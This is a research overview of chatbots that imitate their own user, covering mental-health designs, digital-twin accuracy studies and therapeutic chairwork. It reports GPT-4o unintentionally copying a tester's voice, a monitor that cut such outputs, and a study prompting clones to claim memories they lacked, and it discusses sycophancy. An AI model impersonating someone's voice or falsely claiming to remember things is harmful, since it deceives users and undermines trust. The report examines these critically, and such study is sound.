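# Risks and benefits of AI systems that simulate the user back to themselves

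## What it means for an AI to play its own user

Some chatbots imitate the person who is typing to them. *Talking to an AI Mirror* (Shirvani, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes one built for people with mild mental-health concerns and quotes parts of the conversations. One participant, apparently responding to encouragement, typed that they wished they could believe it. The chatbot replied that believing in ourselves is the hardest part, and added, "We're more capable than you give ourselves credit for." The participant then confessed to sometimes feeling like the most useless person in the world, while knowing this wasn't true, and signed off with "Thanks me, you've been great".

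The odd shift from "you" to "ourselves" reflects the researchers' instruction that the program act as if it were the same person as the user, speaking from the future. Its first message introduced it as the user from the future, then added that it was technically an AI version made from the user's data.

A self-clone is an AI system that imitates its own user. A year later, much the same team used a slightly narrower definition in *Cloning the Self for Mental Well-Being* (Shirvani, Crowley and colleagues, 2026), for which they interviewed 16 mental-health professionals and 6 prospective users about the idea. Their self-clone is a text chatbot that copies how someone thinks and talks, for that person's use only. Text isn't essential, though. A self-clone can also have a copy of the user's voice, or a photograph of the user's face aged by several decades.

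### Clones that are not self-clones

Many AI systems imitate real people, but most are not self-clones. *Mimetic Models* (McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes four roles that help to sort them. The target is the person the model imitates, the creator builds the model, the operator puts it to use, and the interactor interacts with it. In a self-clone, the target and the interactor are the same person. The creator is usually someone else, such as a company or a research group.

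A clone of someone else simulates a person other than the user, such as a celebrity or someone who has died. Chatbots that play the dead are often called griefbots. *Identity from the Outside* (2026), a conceptual paper on personality clones, describes a system built to match a dead person closely as "optimized to be hard to disbelieve" and questions whether this is clearly good for the mourner. A mourner can check such a clone only against memory, while users of a self-clone can compare it with themselves. But people are imperfect judges of themselves too, especially of who they used to be.

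When a clone interacts with other people, it acts on behalf of the person it imitates. Most of what McIlroy-Young and colleagues wrote about "models of oneself" concerns this case, such as a model that answers your e-mail in your style or a chess coach's model that plays many students at once. In *Social Media Clones*, Liu, Shirvani and colleagues (2025) showed eight imagined designs to 32 social media users. One design turned down invitations on the user's behalf, and another regularly liked and commented on friends' posts. The risks in these cases are largely about reputation and trust, because the recipient may mistake the clone's message for yours, whereas a self-clone interacts only with you.

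Ordinary chatbots are the easiest to confuse with self-clones, because they too can be warm, personal and agreeable. In an example from the philosophy paper *Knowing oneself with and through AI* (2025), a user tells the chatbot Claude about an uncomfortable conversation at work, and Claude remarks on how brave they were. By offering a reading of the event that the user might not have reached alone, the chatbot shapes the user's story about themselves, but it speaks as a stand-in for another person rather than as the user.

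Agreeing with someone is also different from imitating them. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy, and a self-clone may or may not have it. In the 2025 experiment, the researchers instructed both the clones and the comparison chatbot, a counsellor named Sam, to empathise and to reflect the user's feelings in their tone. Conversely, a self-clone can contradict its user. In one mock-up that Shirvani and colleagues showed to prospective users in the 2026 study, a user takes a manager's silence in a meeting to mean that the user's comment was stupid. The clone, which can draw on the user's earlier messages, answers that the manager was probably distracted by an upcoming board presentation.

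### The mirror and its variants

A self-clone need not present the user as they are today. A mirror persona does. A variant persona presents a past, future, idealised or partial version instead. The 2026 interviews produced a use for each:

| Persona | Whom the user talks to | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mirror | The user as they are now | To hear familiar thoughts from outside, where they are easier to examine |
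| Past self | The user at an earlier age, for instance as a child | To go back over an old experience and the thinking that went with it |
| Future self | The user some years or decades on | To look at a present worry or choice from beyond it |
| Ideal self | The user with some trait changed, such as more confidence | To try out a change before making it, or to have a role model |
| Single part | One strand of the user's thinking, such as the inner critic | To answer that part, or to notice how unreasonable it sounds |

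The inner critic is the part of a person's inner dialogue that attacks or belittles them. An often-cited example of a simulated past self is the chatbot that the artist Michelle Huang made from her childhood diaries. The standard example of a simulated future self is *Future You* (2024), in which Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues let people chat with a version of themselves at 60. Its profile picture was a photograph of the user, edited to look older. In one sample of generated text, the older self recalls helping a struggling student pass a biology class. A follow-up, *Future You* (2025), compared several ways of presenting the future self and several newer models.

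Some designs simulate several parts of the user at once. *InnerPond* (Jeon, Choi and colleagues, 2026) asked 17 young adults who were torn between two careers to represent their competing inner voices as separate AI characters, which could talk to each other and to the user. The designers first imagined a group chat that worked as a debating arena, but dropped it because it implied that one voice had to win. Their second version used stones, which made the voices look too separate. They settled on lotus leaves, which float apart but share roots.

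Some people also create chatbots that mirror themselves without any researcher suggesting it. In *Customizing Emotional Support*, Zheng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave 22 people with moderate to high loneliness a website where they could create whatever chatbots they liked. The group created 118 characters, and three participants made some kind of mirror of themselves. One of the three asked for a "shadow" that believed silence solves most problems in life, and told it not to bother with comforting words.

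The choice between mirror and variant is partly a choice about how much accuracy to aim for. Two terms help here. Fidelity is how closely a simulation matches what the person would say or do, as measured against the person. Believability is how far users accept the simulation as a representation of themselves, whatever its fidelity. A faithful mirror has an obvious drawback, which one counsellor in the 2026 interviews put bluntly: a perfect clone would copy the client's narcissism, insecurities and fears along with everything else. Several of the prospective users didn't want a perfect copy either. They wanted somebody they might become. On the other hand, the interviewers concluded that a clone which strays too far stops being believable as the user at all. (The people interviewed had explanations and scenarios to go on rather than a working self-clone, so these are informed guesses.)

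A future self avoids some of this. Of the ten possible uses Shirvani and colleagues drew up for the 2025 experiment, six relied at least partly on the user's present self and only two on a future self. They still built a future self, partly because AI models tend to be positive, and a user can attribute an oddly cheerful or mature reply to the years in between. This is a sensible design decision, but it makes the simulation more believable without improving its fidelity, which nobody can measure when a 25-year-old user is talking to a simulated 60-year-old self.

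### Inner dialogue and self-distancing

The idea behind all these personas is that people already talk to themselves. Psychologists call the silent version inner speech, which *Inner Speech* (Alderson-Day and Fernyhough, 2015) defines as the experience of language without audible articulation. In the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky's influential account of its origin, children first talk with a caregiver, then talk aloud to themselves while they work on a task, and eventually carry on the conversation silently. As the speech becomes silent, it gets shorter, more like notes than sentences. Fernyhough adds that adults mostly think in this condensed form and return to full sentences with turn-taking when they are under stress or facing something hard.

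Inner speech becomes inner dialogue when more than one point of view takes part. Oleś, Brinthaupt and colleagues (2020), in *Types of Inner Dialogues and Functions of Self-Talk*, describe it as an exchange between at least two positions within one person, such as the part that wants to leave a job and the part that is afraid to. Such dialogue is ordinary, and *A thought I can talk to*, a 2026 case study, cites earlier work in which about three quarters of adults recognised some dialogue-like quality in their thinking. It isn't always productive, since the same few voices can repeat the same arguments. An externalised inner dialogue moves the exchange out of the head and onto paper, a chair, an avatar or a chatbot.

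Moving it outside is supposed to help through self-distancing, which means looking at one's own thoughts and situation as an outside observer would. *Effects of positive reappraisal and self-distancing*, a 2023 paper, compares this to being a fly on the wall and contrasts it with self-immersion, in which a person relives an event through their own eyes. One simple way to self-distance is to think about oneself by name or as "you", which *Distanced self-talk increases rational self-interest* describes as a nearly effortless way out of the first-person view. Another, according to the review *Adaptive Reflection on Negative Emotional Experiences*, is to look back at the present from the future, which is close to what a future-self chatbot offers.

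In a 2026 experiment, *The impact of emotion regulation strategies on experiential and physiological responses*, 45 people watched distressing videos while either stepping back from the emotion or sinking into it. Stepping back weakened aspects of what they felt, and sinking in strengthened them. Stepping back also reduced the number of fear words they produced, but had less effect on words for disgust, sadness and anger. The experiment didn't involve a chatbot, and a self-clone could plausibly encourage either response. It puts the user's thoughts on a screen, which favours distance, but the clones in the 2025 experiment also had instructions to match the user's feelings, which might draw the user further in. Some clinicians in the 2026 interviews wanted the clone to speak as "we", for companionship, while others feared this would cause confusion and preferred a clone that was clearly separate.

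### Who supplies the words

A self-clone runs on a language model, a program trained on an enormous amount of text to predict which words are likely to come next. A chatbot gives the model the conversation so far and displays the continuation it produces. There are two main ways to make a general model sound like one person. The first is a prompt, the written instructions and background material that the model receives along with the conversation. Zheng and colleagues told their participants that prompting is like ordering from a waiter, because the more exactly you describe the dish, the more likely you are to get it. The second is fine-tuning, which continues the model's training on a smaller set of chosen examples, so that nobody has to repeat the change in every prompt.

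In the 2025 experiment, each participant first spent about eight minutes comforting Andy, a chatbot playing a friend full of self-doubt. The researchers were drawing on the finding that people tend to give wiser advice to others than to themselves. They put the log of the conversation with Andy into the clone's prompt and instructed the clone to copy the participant's tone, word choice and sentence structure, but never their exact wording. They also instructed it to claim that it remembered feeling the same way, and to assure users that it remembered things they said it ought to know. So the style came from the participant and the claims to remember came from the researchers, while the model wrote the sentences. Shirvani and colleagues describe the result as a way for users to apply their own wisdom to their problems. That is a fair description of the style of support, but it is less clearly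 true of any particular piece of advice.

Self-clones differ from the therapies they resemble because a language model supplies the words. In the exercises known as chairwork, clients supply the words themselves, speaking from different chairs as different parts of the self or as other people. In some avatar therapies, a therapist supplies them, speaking through a figure on a screen.

*Letters from Future Self* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 36 young South Koreans wrote a letter to the person they hoped to be. The exercise was the same for everyone until the reply. Twelve participants then imagined being that future person and wrote the reply themselves, twelve received a reply from a language model playing their future self, and twelve chatted with such a model.

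The difference matters for two reasons. First, a client who speaks as their own inner critic has to find the words, and finding them is much of the exercise. Having a model do this makes the exercise easier for people who struggle to imagine or write, but it may also remove part of the benefit. Second, whatever a client says from the second chair is evidence that the client at least thought of it. A self-clone's sentence is a guess at what someone like the user might say, and it can be a good guess even if the user has never thought it.

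Some cases are mixed. The *InnerPond* participants shaped their inner voices together with the AI. In the study by Zheng and colleagues, one woman who had grown up as a neglected daughter had the chatbot play a mother who favoured sons, and played the beloved son herself. She was exploring another version of herself, but because she supplied its words, the chatbot was not a self-clone by the definition used here.

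Self-clones might help people see their own thinking from outside and accept from themselves the support they would readily give a friend. But they also raise three worries. People may find an argument more convincing because it seems to be their own, which could strengthen a mistaken or self-critical belief. They may lose track of which thoughts were theirs, or mistake a model's guesses for the truth about who they are. And they have to share intimate material before they can know what the imitation will produce or who else might use it.

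## How a model of one person is built and how accurate it is

The simplest way to build a self-clone is to give a language model some of the user's own writing and have it answer as the writer. Michelle Huang did this in 2022 with diaries she had kept from age 7 to 18. In *AI for wonder*, an interview published by the note-taking company Mem, she describes typing out one stack of diaries word for word, then selecting entries because she realised that a second, larger stack would take her until 2025. Most of the entries came from ages 10 to 14, because the later ones sounded jaded to her. She preferred entries that expressed a clear view of the world, but kept some dull days for realism. She gave the selection to GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, and started chatting with it.

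The younger self Huang gave the model was therefore already edited. Some of the model's answers, such as its favourite memories, came straight from the diaries, but it also correctly gave its favourite colour as blue, which Huang says the diaries never state. When she asked which of the world's problems bothered it, it named mental health advocacy, a cause she had taken up only in the previous two or three years. Huang thought the model might have picked up on passages about her own and her friends' mental health.

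The model's answers may have come from the diaries. But blue is also the most common favourite colour, and mental health was a popular topic online by the time OpenAI trained GPT-3, so a model without any diaries might have given the same answers. One conversation isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. Huang didn't much mind, because for her the project was "less about accuracy" than about engaging with a part of herself.

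### From a person's records to a prompt

Other builders start from chat logs, surveys or interviews. Chat logs preserve how someone writes to the people they chat with. Surveys cover a fixed list of topics, while interviews let people bring up what matters to them. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues had an AI interviewer talk with 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. The script, borrowed from a sociology project, asked people for their life stories and their views on issues such as race and policing. The transcripts averaged about 6,500 words.

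Park and colleagues then put the whole transcript into the prompt and instructed the model to imitate the interviewee. This is the most direct method available, but it works only if all the text fits in the prompt. If a user has years of diaries, a program can instead split them into short passages and convert each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When the user sends a message, the program finds the passages whose numbers are closest to the message's and adds only those to the prompt, so the clone can't use any passage the search misses. If the user writes that Sunday dinners make them anxious, the search may return six entries about dinner but not the one about their father's drinking.

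Fine-tuning changes the model itself, but one person rarely leaves enough text to teach a model much beyond their style. Researchers therefore tend to train on many people's answers at once. In a 2026 revision of their paper, Park and colleagues fine-tuned an open model on the participants' responses. It reproduced the spread of opinions in the sample better than a stronger model that was only prompted. In a set of economic games, though, it predicted the same answer for nearly everyone.

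Building a model may take less material than one would expect. In the revision, a model given only a fifth of each interview matched 67.1% of participants' survey answers, compared with 69.4% for a model given the full transcript. A model given a bullet-point summary, which kept the facts but not the person's way of talking, matched 68.7%. So nearly all of the accuracy came from what people said rather than how they said it. If a self-clone reproduces your turns of phrase exactly, that doesn't show it is accurate in other ways.

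Style is also harder to copy than it looks. Companies train chat models to be assistants, which write complete and tidy answers, whereas people typing to a chatbot are often vague and add details as they go. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) found that assistants are poor at playing users, and that better assistants are worse at it. They trained separate models to write the user's side of a conversation, but those models imitate users in general, not a particular person. A self-clone that runs on an ordinary assistant presumably has the same problem as the assistants they tested.

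### Invented memories, voices and faces

Any set of records leaves out most of a person's life. In the 2026 revision, Park and colleagues estimated that the interviews contained explicit answers to about one survey question in ten and some basis for inferring the answers to another four in ten. For example, a participant who mentions being enrolled in school probably doesn't have a supervisor at work. For roughly half the questions, the model had little to rely on except its general knowledge of people.

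A chatbot that plays the user has to state details that a survey simulation can leave unstated, such as what its first job was. Some designers therefore have the model write a life story in advance, as Future You did for its simulated 60-year-olds. They put the invented memories into the prompt alongside the real information so that the chatbot tells the same story each time. This makes the clone more consistent but no more faithful to the user, and unless the designer labels the inventions, the model cannot distinguish them from what the user reported.

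Voice-cloning systems can copy a speaker's timbre from a few seconds of audio, as Shirvani and colleagues note. Usually the language model writes a sentence and a separate program speaks it, but *PersonaPlex* (Roy, Raiman and colleagues, 2026) describes a single model that does both, taking its role from a written prompt and its voice from a speech sample. To test a cloned voice, developers commonly use a speaker-verification model, which judges whether two recordings come from the same person. They also run a speech recogniser to check that the words are intelligible, according to *HeyGen Voice* (2026), a paper from a company that makes talking videos. A clone can pass both tests while saying something its owner would never say. A photograph altered to show the user at 60 is even harder to assess, because there is no real picture of the user at that age to compare it with.

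### How researchers measure fidelity

People don't always give the same answers twice, which makes it harder to measure whether a simulation's answers are right. Park and colleagues had participants fill in the same surveys twice, two weeks apart. They defined normalised accuracy as the simulation's agreement with a person's first answers, divided by the person's own agreement with those answers two weeks later.

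Suppose Maya answers 100 multiple-choice questions. Two weeks later, she answers them again and gives the same answer to 80. Her simulation, which has her interview but not her answers, matches 68 of her original answers. Its normalised accuracy is 68 ÷ 80, or 0.85.

In 2024, Park and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o to simulate individual people and tested the simulations on 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and behaviour. The simulations matched 68.85% of participants' answers, and participants gave the same answer 81.25% of the time when asked again. The average normalised accuracy, which is the first rate divided by the second, was 0.85.

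The simulation got 32 of Maya's 100 answers wrong, so its 85% score doesn't mean that it matched 85% of her answers. A cruder simulation that had only each participant's age, gender, race and political ideology scored 0.71, which in Maya's case means about 57 matches. Random guessing would have matched 27. The two-hour interview therefore added around 11 matches in 100, a real gain but a much smaller one than a reader might assume from the 85% score.

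A high ratio can also come from an inconsistent person rather than a good simulation. Someone who answers yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin will agree with themselves half the time. A simulation that also tosses a coin will match their answers half the time, which gives it a perfect score of 1.0. It therefore helps to look at both rates before dividing them.

Surveys also measure only part of how closely a model resembles someone. *Identity from the Outside* proposes asking a judge to pick the real person from a pair of transcripts. A judge who is right 75% of the time has an advantage of 2 × 0.75 − 1, or 0.5, where zero means the judge can only guess. The result depends on the judge, because a spouse will notice things that a stranger won't. It also depends on whether the judge is asked to identify a human or a particular person, since a chatbot can pass for human without passing for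 anyone in particular. The user of a self-clone is exceptionally well informed as a judge but already knows which of the two is the machine.

### What tests of digital twins have found

Researchers often call a model of one individual a digital twin. The most thorough test so far, *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025), used a public dataset in which more than 2,000 Americans had answered over 500 questions on topics including their personality, abilities and finances. An earlier study of twins built from this dataset had found an average accuracy of 72%, which was 88% of the rate at which participants matched their own answers when asked again. Peng and colleagues invited the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as how willing they were to share a particular article or apply for a particular job, and put the same questions to their twins.

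The study measured accuracy by taking the gap between a person's answer and their twin's as a share of the scale, then subtracting it from one. If you answer 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and your twin answers 6, the gap is one step out of a possible six, so the accuracy is 0.833. The study also measured the correlation between people and their twins on each outcome, which shows whether people who scored higher than others also had higher-scoring twins.

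| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The twins' accuracy was about as high as in the earlier study, but a model with no information about the person did almost as well. The difference in accuracy between models given 500 of the person's answers and models given 14 demographic facts was not statistically significant. The correlation improved with more information but was still weak. Peng and colleagues compare it to the correlation between height and intelligence.

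The correlation can improve while the accuracy doesn't. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people with similar demographics who rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins based on demographics might both answer 3, while twins with the full data might answer 3 and 5. The second pair gets the order right, but each twin is still one point off. This might satisfy a market researcher, because it shows which person feels more in control. It's of little use to someone talking to their own clone, who wants to hear about themselves rather than how they rank among strangers.

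Park and colleagues had reported much higher correlations in 2024, partly because they calculated them differently. For each person, they correlated the person's answers with the simulation's across many questions. A model can score well on this measure by giving the answers most people give.

Better models alone don't seem to solve the problem. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and a fine-tuned version of GPT-4.1, but their best correlation, 0.232, came from ordinary GPT-4.1 with its randomness turned off.

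The 2026 revision by Park and colleagues is more encouraging. They reran their simulations with a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and added survey answers to the interviews. They checked whether each simulation was closer to its own person or to a generic simulation with no personal information. With demographics alone, it agreed with the generic simulation 75% of the time and with the person only 61% of the time, much as Peng and colleagues would have predicted. With the interview and surveys, it agreed with the generic simulation 64% of the time and with the person 73% of the time. The participants agreed with themselves 80% of the time. (Several of the researchers have since founded or invested in companies that sell such simulations, although the data collection came first.)

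I think most of the remaining disagreement comes from the questions. Park and colleagues removed the exact questions they were testing, but the model could still see a person's answers to other questions from the same survey. They suggest that surveys predict attitudes well because "they are like predicting like". Peng and colleagues used new situations that often had little to do with the original 500 questions. A self-clone could face either kind of question. If you've spent an hour telling it about your job, it may be quite accurate about your job, but that is little evidence that it will be accurate about your marriage.

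### Typical errors

In the study by Peng and colleagues, the digital twins' answers varied less from one another than people's answers did on 154 of the 164 outcomes. When a self-clone lacks a fact about the user, it is likely to answer as an average person would, because models tend to fall back on what is typical.

The twins were also more likely than their human counterparts to believe that people are fair and can be trusted, and more willing to pay taxes for other people's healthcare. They were less accurate on topics where one answer looks more respectable than the others. In a self-clone, the same tendency could make a resentful or suspicious user sound kinder than they are. Some users might welcome that, even though it would make the clone less accurate.

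The twins also did too well on questions with a correct answer, tending to get them all right. They made fewer of the usual errors of judgement, except in famous experiments that the model had probably seen in its training data. Park and colleagues had richer data, but in the economic games none of their prompted simulations predicted people's choices better than guessing the average for everyone.

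The average that a model falls back on may also fit some people better than others. The twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views. In the 2026 revision, combining interviews and surveys narrowed the accuracy gaps by education and income but widened the gap by religious attendance. Both research groups studied Americans, and Park and colleagues worked only in English, so the results may not apply to someone from Lagos or Seoul.

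Another error comes from the user, because people describe themselves as they believe they are or as they'd like to be. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may show what people value but not how they act when money or reputation is involved. In the games, simulations given survey answers matched people's choices less closely than those given only demographics. A survey can't detect this kind of error, because the simulation's answers are checked against the person's own self-report. If you wrongly say on a survey that you're patient, a simulation that gives the same answer will be scored as accurate.

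Finally, a prompt doesn't change when the person does. Park and colleagues chose a two-week interval partly because few attitudes should shift in that time, so their results don't show how accurate a simulation would be after two years. *Identity from the Outside* argues that a person's current state is easier to copy than the way experience changes them. By its standard, the best clone would come to differ from the original in the way the original might have come to differ from their earlier self. Adding new diary entries keeps a clone up to date, but it doesn't identify which old entries are no longer true.

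### Why an average doesn't vouch for a sentence

Suppose a self-clone that has matched 70% of your survey answers writes, "We've always hated letting people down." The 70% is an average over questions that somebody else chose, including many that most people answer the same way, so it isn't the probability that this sentence is true. Whether the sentence is true depends on where it came from. You can't tell from reading it whether the model took it from your diary, inferred it from something you said, or produced it because a lot of people hate letting others down.

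A model also has more chances to go wrong in conversation than in a survey, because it isn't limited to a few possible answers and can make several claims at once. If a reply contains five claims about you, and each independently has a 70% chance of being true, all five will be true only about one time in six, and the replies with errors may sound just as much like you.

### Imitation that nobody designed

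An AI system can also imitate its user without being built as a self-clone. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), a safety report on a model that could hold spoken conversations, disclosed that in rare cases during testing the model had unintentionally copied the user's voice. In a clip OpenAI published, the model suddenly says "No!" and then continues in a voice similar to the tester's. It did this from the conversation alone, without a separate voice sample.

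OpenAI didn't explain the cause, as heise's *ChatGPT imitated the user's voice during internal OpenAI tests* points out, and the news site Ars Technica was guessing when it suggested that background noise set it off. The imitation could happen because language models learn to continue both sides of a conversation. Developers later train the model to write only the assistant's turns and to end each one with a marker that makes the program stop and wait for the user. If the model leaves out the marker, the most likely continuation is whatever the user would say next.

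This couldn't affect the voice in older voice assistants. *Causal Analysis and Mitigation of Spurious Onsets in Full-Duplex Speech LLMs* (2026) explains that one program transcribed the user's speech, a language model wrote a reply, and another program read it out, so the language model never received any sound. GPT-4o handles text and sound with a single neural network, so the user's voice is part of what it has to continue.

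OpenAI responded by training the model on examples in its preset voices and adding a second program that checks the output and ends the conversation if the voice changes. In OpenAI's internal tests, the program caught every meaningful deviation. The company still listed unintentional imitation as a weakness of the model, since the program blocks the imitation but doesn't remove the model's tendency to imitate.

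Newer voice models can listen and speak at the same time. One of them, Moshi, models its own speech and the user's in parallel, according to the survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025). *Privacy-Preserving End-to-End Full-Duplex Speech Dialogue Models* (2026) found that the internal state of such models carries information about who is speaking. It proposes disguising the user's voice before the model processes it. This is mainly meant to protect privacy, but it should also leave the model with less of the user's voice to copy by accident.

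OpenAI released its own models of this type in July 2026. The *GPT-Live System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that testers tried to provoke voice cloning and impersonation with the outer layer of safeguards switched off, and found that the models complied with company policy by default. Compliance by default is better than relying on a second program to interrupt, but the result doesn't show how often imitation occurs in ordinary use. Deliberate voice design has also become a product. In December 2025, *Updates for developers building with voice* (Salama, 2025) announced that OpenAI was giving more developers access to custom voices for their apps.

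## How therapists use conversations between parts of the self

In most chairwork today, the client plays all the parts in a conversation with themselves, so the therapist doesn't need a model of the client. Chairwork began as a group activity. In the early 20th century, the psychiatrist Jacob Moreno developed psychodrama, in which members of a group help one person act out a problem. According to the book *Cognitive behavioural chairwork*, Fritz Perls, the founder of gestalt therapy, later made a crucial change in his popular 1960s workshops by having the client play every part. Perls often had clients put the part of them that criticised, their "top-dog", in one chair and the part that took the criticism, their "under-dog", in the other.

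### A two-chair session for self-criticism

Emotion-focused therapy has the most detailed method for conversations between parts of the self. *New Developments in Emotion-Focused Therapy for Social Anxiety Disorder* (Shahar, 2020) describes the steps for people who are afraid of being judged. The therapist places two chairs opposite each other. The client speaks as the inner critic from one chair and answers from the other as the "experiencing self", the part that feels the criticism.

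In an invented example, Ruth has refused to give a speech at her brother's wedding. In the critic's chair, she starts by warning herself, "You'll lose your place, and everyone will see you have nothing to say." She changes chairs, and the therapist asks what it's like to hear that. Ruth says she feels sick and would rather not go to the wedding. Clients often report this kind of anxiety or hopelessness early on, and emotion-focused therapists regard it as a reaction to something more painful. Some clients feel a little better at this point because they have noticed where the anxiety comes from.

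The therapist then sends Ruth back to the critic's chair and asks her to be more specific and less polite. "You're dull," she says. "People invite you because they have to." The therapist encourages this to bring out the shame behind the anxiety. In the other chair, Ruth goes quiet, then says she feels about eleven years old and wants to hide. The therapist acknowledges how painful this is and asks what she needs, rather than trying to persuade her that she is interesting.

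Ruth says, "I need to be allowed to be there without earning it," and the therapist asks her to say that to the critic. This time she gets angry and says, "I've missed ten years of parties because of you. I'm giving the speech." Other clients feel sad about what they have lost, or proud of what they have managed anyway.

Ruth moves back to the critic's chair, and the therapist asks what the critic has been trying to achieve. "They laughed at you at school," Ruth says. "I was making sure it never happened again." Then she adds, "I didn't know it hurt this much." Therapists call this change softening. It doesn't always happen, and a client can also make progress by standing up to a critic that stays harsh. A real client would probably need several sessions to get as far as Ruth.

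A cognitive therapist might instead have asked Ruth what evidence she had that people find her dull. Shahar believes that such beliefs come largely from shame, and that the best way to change shame is to activate another emotion alongside it, such as anger, grief or compassion.

### Related exercises

Other therapies use similar conversations, but they differ in what they move outside the client's head and in who speaks for it.

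| Exercise | What it externalises | Who supplies the words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two-chair dialogue | Two parts of the client that are in conflict | The client, from each chair in turn |
| Empty chair | Another person, such as a parent | The client, sometimes from both chairs |
| Role reversal | How another person sees the client | The client plays the other person, while someone else plays the client |
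| Doubling | Things the client may feel but hasn't said | A helper, speaking as the client |
| Mirroring | How the client behaves | A helper, imitating the client while the client watches |
| Voice Dialogue | One part of the client at a time | The client, answering a facilitator's questions |
| Internal Family Systems | Parts that protect the client or carry old pain | The client, usually in imagination |
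| Future-self letter | The client some years from now | The client, in writing |

The empty-chair exercise is easy to confuse with the two-chair exercise because both use two chairs. Therapists use the empty chair for "unfinished business", the hurt or anger that a client still feels towards someone important. In one of Shahar's examples, a man tells his imagined father that he needed him to "accept me for who I am". Some clients end by forgiving the other person, while others hold them responsible and stop hoping they will change.

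Role reversal, doubling and mirroring come from psychodrama, where other people play the roles. Doubling is the closest of these to a self-clone, because a helper says "I" on the client's behalf. But the helper is guessing, and the client is supposed to correct the guess immediately. A wrong guess can be useful, as when the helper says "I'm furious with her" and the client replies that it's more like disappointment.

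Voice Dialogue is gentler with the critic than the two-chair exercise. The facilitator asks the critic where it came from and what it is trying to do, but doesn't argue with it or press it to change. Internal Family Systems, which the family therapist Richard Schwartz developed, also assumes that harsh parts have protective motives, but clients often work with their eyes closed instead of changing seats. Shirvani and colleagues cite it as one of the therapies that work with self-talk when they describe the background to their self-clone. A future-self letter gives the writer time to think about the reply.

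### Why these conversations might help

One explanation is self-distancing. In *'From a place of vulnerability'* (Indramohan, Brown and colleagues, 2025), nine students and staff at a British university who considered their self-esteem low each had one 60- to 90-minute Voice Dialogue session, and a researcher interviewed them at least a week later. All nine found it useful to change places. Tom said the physical distance let him talk about himself "from a third person's perspective", and Fatima went from crying in one chair to feeling detached in the other. These accounts are good evidence that people can feel distance from a thought after changing seats, but they don't show that the distance made anyone better, since the study had no comparison group and two of its authors ran the sessions.

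Emotion-focused therapists give more weight to emotional arousal followed by a change in the client's feelings. Acting out self-criticism can stir up more emotion than remembering an episode of it, according to *Automated facial expression analysis of participants self-criticising via the two-chair technique*. Shahar describes a study in which patients expressed less shame and more assertive anger as therapy went on. When they grieved in a session, they had fewer symptoms of social anxiety the following week. This fits the theory, but patients who are already improving may find it easier to grieve or get angry.

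Stiegler, Molde and Schanche (2017) tested two-chair dialogue more directly in *Does an emotion-focused two-chair dialogue add to the therapeutic effect*. They gave 21 self-critical people with depression or anxiety five, seven or nine sessions of empathic therapy, then added two-chair dialogues for five sessions. Because people started the dialogues at different times, the researchers could partly separate the exercise's effect from that of more time in therapy. Depression and anxiety fell more once the dialogues began. Self-criticism, which the exercise targets, fell throughout the treatment, but not significantly more with the dialogues.

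*Processing emotions in emotion-focused therapy* (2018), a doctoral thesis from the same project, adds that the sessions with chairs contained more moments of high arousal. Clients described them as "heavy, intense, horrendous, and nice" and found it awkward to talk to a chair.

Emotional arousal and distance seem to work against each other. A session can include both if the client first gets upset in the chairs and later stands back to look at them, but then it is hard to tell which part helped.

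A third possibility is that clients learn to answer themselves kindly by practising. Shahar reports that in studies of recorded sessions, softening was crucial to successful two-chair work. Some programmes also train the skill more deliberately. In a Japanese trial with 40 participants, a seven-week course that included an exercise with a critic, a criticised self and a compassionate self produced large gains in self-compassion compared with a waiting list. The course also taught other techniques, such as meditation, so the gains can't all be credited to the chair exercise. Shahar doubts that practice is the main explanation, and argues that compassion in emotion-focused therapy grows out of earlier anger and grief.

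Finally, clients may come to see the critic as one voice among several. Seven of the nine people in the Voice Dialogue study said that their critic was hard to separate from their sense of who they were. After speaking as the critic for a while, participants noticed that it sounded like people from their past, and Aruna recognised comments from her parents and teachers. Five decided that it was motivated by anxious concern for them. Several found it easier to disagree with the critic afterwards, without trying to get rid of it, and Lisa had started answering hers with "I'm trying" several times a day.

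Six of the nine were surprised by how easily they could speak as the critic, which Sarah found "eerie". The other three struggled with the exercise, and Sanjay kept thinking as himself when he was supposed to answer as his critic.

### What the trials have found

*Experiential therapies including Chairwork* (Ottingerová, Halamová and Szitás, 2026) is a systematic review of 22 randomised trials published up to August 2024. The trials covered depression, trauma, obsessive-compulsive disorder, social anxiety, binge eating, grief, anger and difficult decisions. Some compared chairwork with a waiting list, others with educational groups or established therapies. Outcomes came mostly from questionnaires. The reviewers could not combine the results into a single estimate because the studies were too different and too inconsistent in what they reported.

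Only five of the trials tested chairwork by itself. In the other 17 it was one part of a larger treatment, sometimes not a very large part. In one of the depression trials, therapists used emotion-focused tasks, mainly the chair exercises, in about 28% of sessions after the third, according to the trial report quoted in Good Medicine's *Emotion focused therapy workshop series*.

Many of the trials were also weak. The reviewers rated two at low risk of bias, eight as raising some concerns and 14 at high risk. Those numbers add up to 24 rather than 22, so there is a mistake somewhere, but even if both extra trials are in the high-risk group, more than half of the 22 were at high risk. Common problems were missing data and not registering a plan in advance. Patients and therapists also knew which treatment they were getting or giving, which is hard to avoid when one treatment involves talking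 to an empty chair.

The comparisons with other active treatments are the most informative part of the review:

| Problem and number of people | Compared with | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unfinished business (two trials, 34 and 46) | Educational groups | Chairwork did better |
| Career indecision (48) | Problem-solving | Chairwork did better |
| Grief among Bosnian war widows (119) | Supportive group | Chairwork did better on traumatic grief and avoidance |
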